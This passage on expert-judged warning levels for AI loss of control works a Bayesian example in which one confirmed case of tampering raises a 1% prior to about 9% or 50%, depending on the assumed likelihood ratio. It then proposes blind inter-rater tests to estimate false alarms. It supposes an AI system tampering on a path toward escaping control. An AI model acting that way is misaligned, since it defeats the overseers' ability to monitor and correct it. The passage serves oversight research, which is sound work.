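When experts set a warning level by judging incidents, nobody knows the false-alarm rate or the typical lead time. The same incident might lead one group to raise the level and another to leave it unchanged. Suppose a group starts with a 1% probability that control is at risk and believes tampering is ten times as likely in a system heading toward loss of control as in a safe one. After one confirmed case of tampering, the probability rises to about 9%. If the group instead believes tampering is 100 times as likely, the probability rises to about 50%. There is no record of past losses of control to show which factor is more accurate.

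Some parts of the approach can still be tested. Several teams could independently assign levels to the same case files, including files from ordinary periods, without knowing which contained an incident. Differences between their ratings would show how much a level depends on who assigns it, and the ordinary files would give a first estimate of false alarms. To keep levels comparable over time, each team would need to write down its criteria in advance and re-rate some old files whenever it changed the criteria.
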